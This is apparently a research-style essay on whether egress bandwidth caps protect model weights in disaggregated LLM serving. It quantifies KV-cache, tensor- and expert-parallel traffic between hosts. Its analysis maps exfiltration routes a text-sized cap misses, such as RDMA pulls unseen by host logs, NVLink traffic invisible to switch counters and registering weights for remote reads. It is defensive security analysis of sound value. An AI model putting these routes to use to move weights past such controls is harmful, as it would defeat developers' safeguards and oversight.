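# Fast links between AI inference servers and the protection of model weights

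## What is the narrow-output premise, and which machines does it describe?

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, which the developer produces through months of costly training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on rented machines without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. A company that sells access to a model but keeps its weights secret has the difficult job of keeping them on machines that answer the public all day while preventing anyone from copying them.

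One defence relies on the size of the weights. A leading model's weights take up between hundreds of gigabytes and several terabytes, while an answer to a user takes up a few kilobytes. If the servers that hold the weights can send out only generated text, even an intruder in full control of them would need a long time to get the weights out through a channel sized for text. This is the *narrow-output premise*. An *egress cap* enforces it by limiting how many bytes of outbound traffic a set of machines may send per unit of time. Enforcing a cap requires counting bytes but not judging what they contain, so a cap is simpler to build and check than most security controls.

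The narrow-output premise is most plausible for a single server with one low-bandwidth connection. But companies serve their largest models from many machines, joined by links that could carry the entire weights in seconds or minutes. Whether the premise holds there depends on what those links carry, where they lead, and which machines are inside the boundary where output is capped.

### How a model produces text

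Language models work on *tokens*, fragments of text about as long as a short word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The serving software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Running a trained model is called inference, and it has two phases. *Prefill* processes the whole prompt at once, and *decode* then produces the answer token by token. Researchers at Moonshot AI (the Chinese company behind the Kimi models) and Tsinghua University explain in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) that the phases strain different parts of the hardware. Arithmetic speed is the main limit on prefill, because a chip can work on thousands of prompt tokens in parallel. Memory speed is the main limit on decode, because the chip has to fetch the weights from its memory again at every step and does comparatively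 little arithmetic with them. But both phases compute with the weights, so a machine that does either one must hold all or some of them.

The *KV cache* links the phases. For every token it processes, a conventional model computes a key vector and a value vector in each of its attention layers. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to determine how much of each stored value to mix in. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so the software keeps them instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache usually grows with the length of the text, and for a long prompt it can reach tens of gigabytes.

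Because the two phases suit different hardware, operators of large services now commonly run them on separate machines, which is called *prefill-decode disaggregation*. A prefill machine processes the prompt and sends the resulting KV cache to a decode machine, which generates the answer. A slow transfer leaves expensive chips idle, so operators usually keep both kinds of machine on the same fast network inside one data centre.

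### Two networks in one building

A host is one server, typically with eight GPUs (the chips that do the computing), and it usually connects to two networks. The *front-end network* is an ordinary network that carries users' requests and the answers to them, and connects the host to storage, logging and the administrators' tools. The *back-end fabric* is much faster and connects the GPUs of different hosts.

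Much of the back-end fabric's speed comes from *RDMA* (remote direct memory access). In an ordinary network transfer, the processors and operating systems of both machines handle the data and copy it between buffers. With RDMA, a network card reads or writes another machine's memory directly, without involving that machine's processor. The other machine's operating system therefore has no natural point at which to inspect or count the bytes.

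### Where the premise came from

Ryan Greenblatt proposed the idea in detail in Redwood Research's 2024 *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. A developer would limit the total data that its inference servers can upload so tightly that even an attacker with full control of them could not get the weights out. He estimated about a 25% chance that this could cheaply give a strong guarantee against attackers who don't physically enter the building, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful layer of defence.

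Those two odds are for different claims. The ambitious claim is that a server won't send out enough bytes over the model's whole working life to contain the weights. The modest one is that theft will be slow. The later post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* defends the modest claim. It argues that if an attacker can take the whole model in a single quick operation, noticing the theft makes no difference, because the weights are gone before anyone can respond. A cap gives the people and systems watching for theft time to notice it.

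Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) rules. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) lists "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" first among the company's key security measures. Anthropic wrote that many of the measures followed established practice elsewhere, but called this one more unusual and experimental. Building the controls had already forced the company to find out how data left its systems, which helped its detection work. It expected a larger benefit later, as the limits became low enough that an attacker would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected, even after breaking deep into its systems in other ways. It also described the controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, in case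 those become necessary.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 again lists egress limits first, now among ten notable protections. It describes them more soberly than before, as making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The same report leaves two kinds of attacker outside the scope of ASL-3: state programmes that target the company with novel methods, and insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. These attackers are the most likely to gain full control of an inference server, which is the case that first made upload limits attractive. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the next edition of the report still includes egress limits among the ten controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so an outsider cannot tell whether the egress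 limit has one.

According to updates in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company was sceptical in May, after initial discussions, that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to see how much isolation would reduce productivity, and formed a plan to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had given less attention to the matching physical security. An earlier version of the goal, in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, included "green lines" for limited remote connections. Inference needs some such connection, because a system that serves customers has to send them answers. Isolation removes the other routes out, so the remaining question is how much data this one can carry.

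It is still unclear which machines the premise describes. Anthropic's 2025 text places the limit around "secure computing environments where AI model weights reside", but neither it nor the February 2026 list gives a rate in bytes per second or specifies which links are limited. There are obvious security reasons not to publish these details. Published figures from one serving system help show what the premise means in practice.

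### A cluster to calculate with

*Prefill-as-a-Service* includes a case study of a cluster that serves an internal Moonshot model with one trillion parameters (weights). The main site has 64 NVIDIA H20 GPUs. Each instance, or working copy of the model, occupies eight GPUs, which is one host on the usual eight-GPU server. Three of the eight hosts do prefill and five do decode, and each has 800 gigabits per second of RDMA bandwidth. Four more prefill hosts at a second site use faster H200 GPUs and handle the longer prompts.

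The calculations for this example assume that the weights take up 1 TB, or one byte per parameter. This is a round figure and may be too large for this hardware. Eight standard H20s, with 96 GB of memory each, hold 768 GB, so a real deployment would have to store the weights more compactly or use a version of the chip with more memory. A smaller file would shorten every theft time below in proportion.

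The researchers measured how long each phase takes and fed the timings into a model of the whole system. It yields a maximum of 3.24 requests per second. Prompts average about 27,000 tokens and every answer has 1,024. The imbalance helps the defender, because prompts travel inwards and only answers have to leave. At two bytes per token, the cluster's entire useful output is

$$3.24 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 \ \text{bytes} \approx 6.6 \ \text{kB per second},$$

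and at that rate the weights would take

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{6.6 \times 10^{3}\ \text{bytes per second}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 4.8\ \text{years}$$

to leave. (The paper is about throughput and has no such calculation in it.) Two bytes can number 65,536 different tokens. Many vocabularies are larger than that, and a token sent as plain English text takes around four bytes, which would cut the time to 2.4 years. Either way the premise looks strong for this cluster. An attacker would need years, and during those years the stolen bytes would have to displace every answer that the users had paid for.

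### Headroom and scale

A real cap cannot sit exactly at the average output. Traffic comes in bursts, and a cap with no slack would cut off paying users at the busiest moment of the day. Suppose the average output is $r$ bytes per second and the operator sets the cap at $h$ times that. An attacker who leaves the users' traffic alone, so as not to attract attention, can use the slack, and a file of $W$ bytes then takes

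$$T = \frac{W}{(h-1)\,r}.$$

If the cap is twice the average, the slack equals the normal output, so the time needed is still 4.8 years. It falls to 194 days if the cap is ten times the average.

Packet headers also use bandwidth. Services usually stream answers to users, and if each token were sent in its own packet over standard internet protocols, the headers, at 40 bytes or more each, would add up to about 133 kB per second, twenty times as much as the tokens themselves. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt suggested that the servers avoid this by bundling tokens from many users into one message, possibly with a purpose-built protocol. A developer who doesn't do this has to set the cap high enough to fit the headers too, and an attacker may be able to write data into some of that space.

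Scale has a larger effect than either. The next table extends the same arithmetic to groups of identical clusters behind one shared cap.

| Clusters behind one cap | Normal text output | Time for 1 TB, cap at twice the average | Time for 1 TB, cap at ten times the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 kB/s | 4.8 years | 194 days |
| 100 | 660 kB/s | 17 days | 1.9 days |
| 1,000 | 6.6 MB/s | 42 hours | 4.7 hours |

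The last row is plausible. Rough estimates in the discussion of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* put OpenAI's output at about 1 TB of text a day, which is what some 1,700 clusters like Moonshot's would produce. Another estimate there puts output at 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day, and the weights at 1 to 10 TB. These are outsiders' guesses and could be off by a lot, but if they are roughly right, the weights could leave in about a day under a cap set for a whole large data centre, so the ambitious claim that they could never fit through fails at that scale.

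The modest claim holds up better. One participant in that discussion objected that an attacker who used the full channel for a day would make every user's request fail that day, and someone would notice. An attacker can use only the spare capacity, plus whatever data can be hidden in genuine answers. Greenblatt expected hiding data in answers to work poorly, since users read them and would notice if they became strange.

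Compression could restore some of the margin. In Greenblatt's scheme, a second, weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, runs inside and outside the cap. The machines inside send only the information needed to correct the weaker model's guesses, so predictable tokens require almost no data. He thought a hundredfold reduction in data plausible, to about 0.1 bits per token, but called himself "radically uncertain".

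Model size also matters. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions egress limits as a proposal that relies on frontier weights filling hundreds of gigabytes or more. A small, cheap model is the worst case, because it sends out enormous traffic relative to the size of its weights. Greenblatt conceded that his scheme would protect such models less well, and was unsure how much they needed protecting.

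A developer can also improve on the lower rows of the table by giving each cluster its own tight cap. The first row then applies to an intruder in one cluster, however large the rest of the fleet is. But this works only if data can leave the cluster by just one route, which is an assumption behind the calculations so far.

With one instance per host, each of the eight hosts at the main site and the four at the second site holds a complete copy of the weights. Only the five decode hosts produce answers for users. Prefill hosts produce KV cache, which at the main site leaves over an RDMA connection of 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second. That bandwidth is about 15 million times the text output rate of the whole cluster, and enough to move 1 TB in ten seconds. A cap on the path to users does not limit any of this traffic.

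## How much data does splitting prefill from decode send between hosts?

In the example cluster, the prefill hosts send KV cache to the decode hosts over RDMA. The amount of data depends on the design of the model's attention layers, the length of the prompts, and whether a conversation stays on the same decode host between turns.

### Why operators split the phases

Prefill and decode suit different hardware, and they interfere with each other when they share a GPU. A long new prompt takes up the GPU's arithmetic units while other users wait for the next token of their answers. Li, Liu and colleagues measured this effect in *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026), using one NVIDIA H100 GPU running Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. With 200 answers in progress, a single 1,024-token prompt slowed decoding by about 48%.

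Separate hosts remove this interference. They also let the operator size each phase independently, adding prefill hosts when prompts get longer and decode hosts when more users are waiting for answers. According to Li and colleagues, all the major serving frameworks support the split, and DeepSeek and Google's Gemini use it in production. But every request's cache then has to cross a network. AMD's *PD disaggregation*, a guide for operators, therefore recommends starting without the split and adding it once interference becomes a problem.

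### The path of one request

The steps below follow vLLM's *NixlConnector Usage Guide*, the documentation for one common open-source serving engine.

1. A router receives the user's request and forwards it to a prefill host.
2. The prefill host runs the prompt through the model and keeps the resulting cache in blocks of its own memory. It tells the router where the blocks are.
3. The router sends the request and the location of the blocks to a decode host.
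4. The decode host copies the blocks out of the prefill host's memory over RDMA.
5. The decode host generates the answer, and the tokens travel back through the router to the user.

Only the fourth step moves much data. The router handles text and short control messages, and the cache never passes through it.

The prefill and decode hosts each hold a complete set of model weights throughout, so an intruder on either has weights within reach before any cache is sent. In the example commands from vLLM and AMD, both workers load the same model. *PrefillShare* (2026) describes a variant in which one base model does the prefill for several specialised models, which do the decoding. Each side still runs a complete model, though not the same one.

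### How RDMA moves the cache

Before another machine can reach a region of memory over RDMA, software on the host has to *register* it. Registration pins the region so that the operating system can't move it, and produces a remote key. Any machine with a connection to the host, the region's address and its key can then use the region directly, without involving the operating system again. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in the transfer library used at the search company Perplexity AI.

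RDMA supports two-sided messages, in which the receiver prepares a buffer and the sender fills it. The cache usually travels by one-sided writes or reads instead, which access the other machine's memory without involving its processor.

A system can therefore push the cache or pull it. In Mooncake, a transfer system that Moonshot AI helped develop, the prefill host pushes the cache by writing it into the decode host's GPU memory. In the vLLM sequence above, the decode host pulls the cache by reading it from the prefill host.

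In a pull system, data leaves the prefill host without any program there sending it, so software that monitors that host's outgoing messages would miss the transfer. vLLM can log the size of every transfer, but an intruder who controls the serving software also controls its logs. A trustworthy byte count has to come from somewhere the intruder doesn't control, such as a network switch.

Remote keys are a similarly limited defence. They stop a peer from reading memory that the host hasn't registered, so a peer with only the keys to the cache normally can't read the weights. But software on the host chooses what to register, so an intruder who controls the host can register the weights.

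If the decode host waits for prefill to finish before it fetches the cache, the full transfer time adds to the user's wait for the first token. Many systems avoid this by streaming the cache layer by layer. A model computes its layers in order, and a layer's keys and values are final once that layer has processed the tokens, so the system can send them while it computes the next layer.

Licker and colleagues implemented this with pushes, in which the decode host reserves memory and sends the prefill host its address, and the prefill host writes each layer's share of the cache there as soon as it is ready. They tested the system with Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, on H200 GPUs with 400 gigabits per second of network bandwidth each. For a prompt of 131,072 tokens, processed in chunks, computing each layer for one chunk took 34.9 milliseconds and sending that layer's cache took 1.6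 milliseconds. The first token arrived after 17.06 seconds, compared with 16.74 seconds without the split. They attributed most of the 0.32-second delay to an extra decoding step rather than the transfer.

### How many bytes each token adds

An attention layer contains several *heads*, which compare tokens in parallel, each in its own way. In the original design every head stores its own keys and values. *Grouped-query attention* saves memory by letting several heads share one set. The cache then grows with each token by

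$$2 \times L \times H_{kv} \times d \times b \ \text{bytes},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H_{kv}$ the number of key-value heads in each layer, $d$ the number of values in each head's vector, and $b$ the bytes per value. The factor of two counts the key and the value.

Llama-3.3-70B, another of Meta's open models, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. At two bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes to the KV cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives 41.9 GB for a 128,000-token context on Llama-3-70B, which has the same cache size per token. The model's weights take up about 140 GB at two bytes each, so the caches for four prompts of that length hold more data than the weights.

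Newer designs shrink the cache in several ways. *Latent attention* compresses a token's keys and values in each layer into one short vector that all the heads share, so the formula no longer includes the number of heads or the factor of two. *Sliding-window attention* keeps keys and values for only a fixed number of recent tokens, so a layer's cache stops growing once the window is full. *Linear attention* updates a fixed-size state as each token arrives instead of storing a separate record of each token. Many recent models combine a few full-attention layers with more windowed or linear ones, and only the full-attention layers add to the cache as a long prompt gets longer.

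The next table applies these formulas to four open models, at two bytes per value. The model dimensions come from *KV-LTM* (2026) and, for the Qwen model, *Minima-KV* (2026). The last column gives the total for 32,768 tokens.

| Model | Attention | Bytes per token | Cache for 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Grouped-query in all 80 layers | 327,680 | 10.7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 class | Latent in all 61 layers | 70,272 | 2.3 GB |
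| Qwen3.6-27B | Grouped-query in 16 of 64 layers, linear in the rest | 65,536 | 2.1 GB, plus fixed state |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | Latent in 7 of 27 layers, linear in the rest | 8,064 | 0.26 GB, plus fixed state |

A larger model doesn't necessarily have a larger cache. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about nine times as many as Qwen-2.5 72B, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts its cache at 70 KB per token against Qwen's 327 KB. *KV-LTM* points out that serving software loses much of this saving if it decompresses the latent vectors before storing them. Storing each value in one byte instead of two halves the figures in the table, apart from some overhead.

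The trillion-parameter model in the example cluster combines linear and latent attention. *Prefill-as-a-Service* reports that its cache for a 32K-token prompt is 701.3 MiB (735 MB), or about 22 kB per prompt token, compared with 2 bytes for an output token. Part of the cache is the fixed state of the linear layers, which the prefill host has to send even for a short prompt. At 1K tokens the cache is already 190.8 MiB, or about 195 kB per token. Between 32K and 128K tokens, each further token adds only about 17 kB.

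So even a model designed for a small cache sends 735 MB between hosts to produce an answer that takes up about 2 kB.

### How fast a host produces cache

With layer-by-layer streaming, the network has to carry the cache as fast as prefill produces it. *Prefill-as-a-Service* defines this rate, the *KV throughput* of one instance, as

$$\Phi_{kv}(l) = \frac{S_{kv}(l)}{T_{prefill}(l)},$$

where $S_{kv}(l)$ is the size of the cache for a prompt of $l$ tokens and $T_{prefill}(l)$ is the time prefill takes. The researchers measured it for six open models on eight H200 GPUs. The results are in gigabits per second (Gbps), and a gigabyte is eight gigabits.

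| Model | Attention | 1K tokens | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Grouped-query | 4.94 | 32.87 | 59.93 | 47.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | Grouped-query | 4.12 | 22.42 | 33.35 | 21.50 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Three linear layers to one grouped-query | 4.13 | 6.28 | 8.25 | 7.47 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Five sliding-window layers to one grouped-query | 0.82 | 2.85 | 4.66 | 4.71 |
| Kimi Linear | Three linear layers to one latent | 1.19 | 2.29 | 3.87 | 4.88 |
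| Ring-2.5-1T | Seven linear layers to one latent | 7.27 | 4.47 | 2.59 | 1.46 |

At 32K tokens, MiniMax-M2.5 produces cache about thirteen times as fast as MiMo-V2-Flash. The rate falls again at 128K tokens for the two models with grouped-query attention in every layer, because prefill time for prompts that long grows roughly with the square of the length, while the cache grows only in proportion to length.

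These comparisons don't isolate the effect of attention design, because the models range from 48 billion to a trillion parameters and a slow prefill lowers the rate just as a small cache does. Anything that speeds up prefill without shrinking the cache raises the rate. Faster chips do this, and so does *sparse attention*, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones but still requires sending the cache for all of them.

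For a group of $N$ prefill GPUs, with $P$ GPUs in each instance, the outgoing bandwidth has to be at least about

$$B_{out} \approx \frac{N}{P}\,\Phi_{kv}(L_{avg}),$$

where $L_{avg}$ is the average length of new input per request. For 512 H200s and prompts of 32K tokens, the formula gives 3.8 terabits per second for MiniMax-M2.5 and about 170 Gbps for Ring-2.5-1T. MiniMax-M2.5 would therefore send a terabyte of cache out of its prefill hosts about every two seconds in normal operation.

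The example cluster needs far less bandwidth. Its model produces cache at 3.19 Gbps on eight H200s with 32K-token prompts. Interpolating between the published cache sizes gives about 640 MB for an average prompt of 27,000 tokens. At 3.24 requests per second, the prefill hosts together send about 2 GB per second, or 1 TB about every eight minutes, which is still about 300,000 times the cluster's text output.

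### What happens on a slow link

NVIDIA's figures suggest that an operator worried about these links has little room to slow them down. The *Disaggregated Inference Communication Guide* for Dynamo, NVIDIA's serving software, gives a wait of about 98 seconds for the first token when the cache travels over TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic. It gives 0.2 to 0.5 seconds with RDMA, and describes the difference as 200- to 500-fold.

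Only the 98 seconds was measured, on an Amazon p5.48xlarge server. NVIDIA estimated the RDMA range from hardware specifications, and elsewhere in the guide describes it as the delay the transfer adds, not the whole wait. NVIDIA's best measured result for a fast network comes from the same type of server with EFA, Amazon's own version of RDMA. With the split, Llama-3.1-8B took 210 milliseconds to produce the first token after an 8,000-token prompt, compared with 173 milliseconds without it.

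The TCP figure is also a poor guide to what TCP can do. The transfer ran at about 100 MB per second, while NVIDIA lists 1 to 3 GB per second as normal for TCP, and the guide doesn't specify the model or the prompt length. AMD puts the slowdown from accidentally falling back to TCP at only 5 to 20 times. Still, 100 MB per second was far too slow for NVIDIA's users, yet it is fast enough to move 1 TB in under three hours. A model with a small cache could tolerate a slower link, but the link would still have to be much faster than the text output.

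### Agent sessions

The figures so far are for new prompts, but an AI coding agent repeatedly runs a command, adds the result to a long history, and calls the model again. vLLM (2026) reported in September that such workloads were becoming a major source of its traffic. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3/5.2*, a deployment guide for two open models, uses settings for a median input of 64K tokens, most of it already cached, and a median output of 400 tokens. For the model in the example cluster, those medians correspond to about 1.3 GB of cache and 800 bytes of output.

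Yoon and Yu (2026), in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, used a record of 4,300 coding-agent sessions from 43 developers to study how splitting prefill from decode affects the network. Among the turns that fit into a 128K-token window, the median context was 66,700 tokens, of which only 1,100 were new.

The prefill host can keep the cache from earlier turns and compute only the new tokens, so prefill is short. But if the router sends the turn to a decode host that doesn't have the earlier cache, the cache for the whole conversation has to cross the network in that short time. The cluster formula above doesn't cover this case because it includes only the cache for new input.

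For Llama-3.1-70B on H100 GPUs, Yoon and Yu calculated that these turns need a median of 28.6 GB per second from each GPU for the transfer to finish within the prefill. Eight such GPUs would need about 1.8 terabits per second, roughly thirty times the highest figure in the table above. This is a burst rate, not a daily average, and it comes from a fit to 33 measured prefill runs. Yoon and Yu also chose a model with a large cache, and a hybrid model would need much less bandwidth.

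How often a conversation's full cache moves between hosts depends on the router. Moonshot's Mooncake and DeepSeek choose the decode host by load and send it the full cache on every turn. In Yoon and Yu's modelled replay, only 7.6% of turns need the full transfer if the router keeps each session on one decode host where possible. Production data from one Alibaba application suggest that transfers can take substantial time. Over a week, the hourly average transfer time was typically 1.1 times the prefill time.

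*Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but its claim is that transferring the cache adds relatively little delay for agents. Prefill for a long first prompt takes so long that the transfer hardly adds to the wait, and if later turns stay on the decode host, there is nothing more to transfer. The prefill host must still send the first prompt's whole cache to the decode host.

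Li and colleagues tested a system that can let a decode host process the new tokens of a follow-up turn itself, using the cache it already has. Adding tokens to an existing cache slowed the other answers by only about 2%, and the wait for the first token on later turns fell by about 68%. No fixed rule worked best for every workload, so the system decides for each request where to process the new tokens. *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) also runs some first prompts on decode hosts, which is possible only because those hosts have the full model. An operator could use such methods to reduce normal traffic between hosts considerably, but the links would be just as fast, and an intruder could use whatever capacity the cache transfers left free.

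### Sending cache back to prefill

In the usual arrangement, cache travels only from prefill to decode. Li and colleagues call this a defining property of the split. The prefill host therefore can't access the cache a decode host builds while writing an answer, so it has to compute that cache again on the next turn.

vLLM now offers an option that avoids the repeated work. The decode host keeps its cache for up to eight minutes after a turn. When the user sends the next message, the prefill host reads that cache over RDMA, processes only the new tokens, and makes the result available to the decode host in the usual way. The option is off by default.

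*DualPath* (2026) also proposes sending cache from decode hosts to prefill hosts, but to speed up loading from storage. Prefill hosts often have to load old cache from storage, and their storage connections become a bottleneck while those of the decode hosts are idle. DualPath loads some of the cache through the decode hosts, which pass it to the prefill hosts over RDMA.

Both methods send gigabytes of legitimate traffic in both directions. A filter that let bulk data pass only from prefill to decode would disable both methods, and it would sit between two groups of machines that each hold the weights.

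## Which links carry the model's own computation, or the weights themselves?

In the example cluster, each host holds a complete copy of the model, so the hosts exchange only cache. When a model doesn't fit on one host, the operator splits it across several, and those hosts exchange intermediate results for every token during both prefill and decode.

The example is close to that limit. PyPI's *Checkpoint Engine*, the package page for Moonshot's weight-updating tool, lists benchmarks in which one copy of Kimi K2, another trillion-parameter model, runs on 16 H20 GPUs with 8-bit weights. If the weights in the example really took up 1 TB, each copy would also need two standard H20 hosts.

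### Tensor parallelism

Each layer of a language model has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and both multiply a token's vector by large matrices. *Tensor parallelism* divides those matrices among several GPUs. *Megatron-LM* (2019) set out a way of dividing them that a recent survey, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), still describes as common:

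1. Each GPU computes some of the attention heads, without needing anything from the other GPUs.
2. It multiplies the result by its own rows of the block's output matrix. This gives a vector of full length, but the values in it are only partial sums.
3. The GPUs add their partial sums together, and every GPU receives the total. This operation is an *all-reduce*.
4. In the feed-forward block, each GPU holds some columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second, so the block ends with another all-reduce.

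Every layer therefore needs two all-reduces. In a common method the GPUs form a ring and pass pieces of the vector around it, so that each of $n$ GPUs sends $2(n-1)/n$ times the size of the vector. For a model with $L$ layers and vectors of $h$ values (the *hidden size*), at $b$ bytes per value, each GPU sends

$$2 \times L \times h \times b \times \frac{2(n-1)}{n} \ \text{bytes per token}.$$

Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192. When it is split over eight GPUs at two bytes per value, each GPU sends about 4.6 MB per token, which is 14 times the size of the token's KV cache.

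Delay is a bigger obstacle than volume. This model needs 160 all-reduces for each token, and each has to finish before the computation can continue. They add 1.6 milliseconds per token if each takes 10 microseconds, but 160 milliseconds if each takes a millisecond, which is too slow for a live conversation. Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues (2025) likewise put the delay that tensor parallelism can tolerate at tens of microseconds in *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic*, a draft for the internet's main standards body.

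Operators therefore usually keep tensor parallelism on NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection between GPUs. In DeepSeek's H800 servers, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, NVLink delivers about 160 GB per second to each GPU in practice, compared with about 40 GB per second from the GPU's network card. NVLink can now also connect GPUs in different servers, and in NVIDIA's NVL72 systems it joins 72 GPUs spread over many machines in one rack. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies*, a reference design for these racks, gives each GPU a further 800 gigabits per second on the back-end fabric. The machines in such a rack can exchange any data, including weights, over NVLink, and a byte counter on the back-end switches would not register that traffic.

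Some systems do run tensor parallelism between servers. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes running each copy of Kimi K2 with 32-way tensor parallelism across four eight-GPU servers. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), a post about the open-source serving engine SGLang, lists a 64-way configuration for another large model, GLM-5. Both set-ups generate text for training, so no customer is waiting for the next token.

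*Pipeline parallelism* sends far less data. It gives each host consecutive layers, so only one vector per token crosses from each host to the next. At a hidden size of 7,168 and two bytes per value, each vector is about 14 kB. But the hosts work on a token one after another, so adding hosts doesn't make an individual answer faster.

### Expert parallelism

Many of the largest open models use a *mixture-of-experts* design. In most of their layers, the feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a small component called the gate selects a few of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 61 layers, all but the first three of which have experts. Each of these 58 layers has one *shared* expert that processes every token and 256 others, from which the gate selects eight per token. The model therefore uses only 37 billion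 of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

*Expert parallelism* places different experts on different GPUs. In every expert layer, two exchanges take place:

- In the *dispatch*, the GPU that computed a token's attention sends the token's vector to each GPU that holds one of the chosen experts.
- In the *combine*, those GPUs send their results back, and the first GPU adds them up in proportions set by the gate.

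DeepSeek sends the vectors out at one byte per value and the results back at two, to preserve accuracy. The vectors have 7,168 values, so before any savings a token generates

$$8 \times 7{,}168 \times 3 \ \text{bytes} \times 58 \approx 10 \ \text{MB}$$

of traffic. The KV cache for the same token takes up 70 kB and crosses the network once. The token itself, if it is part of the answer, takes up about two bytes.

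*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* counts nine transfers per layer in its estimate of communication time, because it includes the shared expert. That would raise the total to 11.2 MB. However, DeepSeek reduces traffic between hosts by limiting each token to experts on at most four hosts. The sender can send a vector once to each host, where NVLink passes it to the right GPUs, and each host can add its results together before returning them. This cuts the traffic between hosts to at most 5 MB per token. The technical report describes this method for prefill, but decode sends directly to each GPU over the network to reduce delay. Decode therefore reduces traffic between hosts only when a chosen expert happens to be on the sender's host.

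A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, needs somewhat less. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but routes each token to six experts in each of its 61 layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the same figure of three bytes per value for each pair of token and expert, which works out to about 7.9 MB per token.

### How large the serving groups are

In its 2024 report, DeepSeek gave the smallest unit as 4 hosts with 32 GPUs for prefill and 40 hosts with 320 GPUs for decode. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a later DeepSeek deployment with 4 hosts for prefill and only 18 hosts, or 144 GPUs, for decode. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a deployment on 12 hosts with 96 H100 GPUs, which also splits prefill from decode.

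In the 18-host group, each GPU generates an average of 1,850 tokens per second. At 10 MB per token, each GPU sends about 18.5 GB per second, and a host with eight GPUs sends about 148 GB per second. This is a slight overestimate because it includes transfers between GPUs on the same host. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 671 GB at one byte per parameter, so each host normally sends that much data about every four and a half seconds. A cap sized for text therefore can't be applied to such a host.

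Slower links would make the model generate text more slowly. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates the best possible speed if each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. With 400 gigabits per second per GPU, the two exchanges in a layer take 121 microseconds, and a user gets at most 67 tokens per second. With NVLink at 900 GB per second, the limit rises to about 1,200. Network performance also matters in real systems. Licker and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 on 64 H200 GPUs over Amazon's network, with 32 requests on each GPU. Replacing an older communication library with their own raised the speed from 4.9 to 32 tokens per second. Fressancourt and colleagues write that expert parallelism can tolerate delays of milliseconds, but this seems too generous for decode. With two exchanges in each of 58 layers, one millisecond per exchange would add 116 milliseconds to every token.

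*DeepSeek-V4* describes a design that leaves some room to limit link speed. It splits the experts into small groups and transfers data for one group while computing another, so the transfers add no time as long as the network keeps up with the chips. For V4-Pro, each GB per second of bandwidth is enough for 6.1 trillion operations per second, and more bandwidth than that brings diminishing returns. But a chip performing 1,000 trillion operations per second would still need about 163 GB per second.

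### What one host in a group holds

Splitting a model across hosts gives the defender some protection, because no single host in the group has all of the weights. In DeepSeek-V3, each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 values in each of 58 layers, or about 2.55 billion parameters in total. The 256 experts contain 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

In the 18-host decode group, each GPU holds two of those experts, plus the shared one and the attention layers. A host with eight GPUs therefore holds at most 16 different experts, which with everything else comes to about 58 billion parameters, or 9% of the model. In the 4-host prefill group, a host holds up to 30%. An intruder who controls one host has to get the rest of the model from the others, and the fabric connecting them can transfer it in seconds. The intruder still needs access to the other hosts' memory, but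 all the hosts run the same software, so a flaw that gives access to one may well give access to the rest.

Some designs go further and put attention and experts on different machines. Attention needs memory for the KV cache, while experts need many tokens at once to use their chips well, so separating them lets the operator choose the type and number of machines for each. All dispatch and combine traffic then has to cross between the two groups. In a model like DeepSeek-V3, the attention machines would hold only about 2% of the parameters, and the expert machines nearly all the rest.

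*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a deployment that runs vision encoding, which turns images into vectors the language model can process, on its own machines, separate from those used for prefill and decode.

### Loading weights from other hosts

Hosts in a serving cluster also send each other the weights themselves. NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* announcement calls moving weights around a cluster "extremely common". A host needs the weights when it starts up, when the operator adds capacity, and when a new version of the model replaces the old one.

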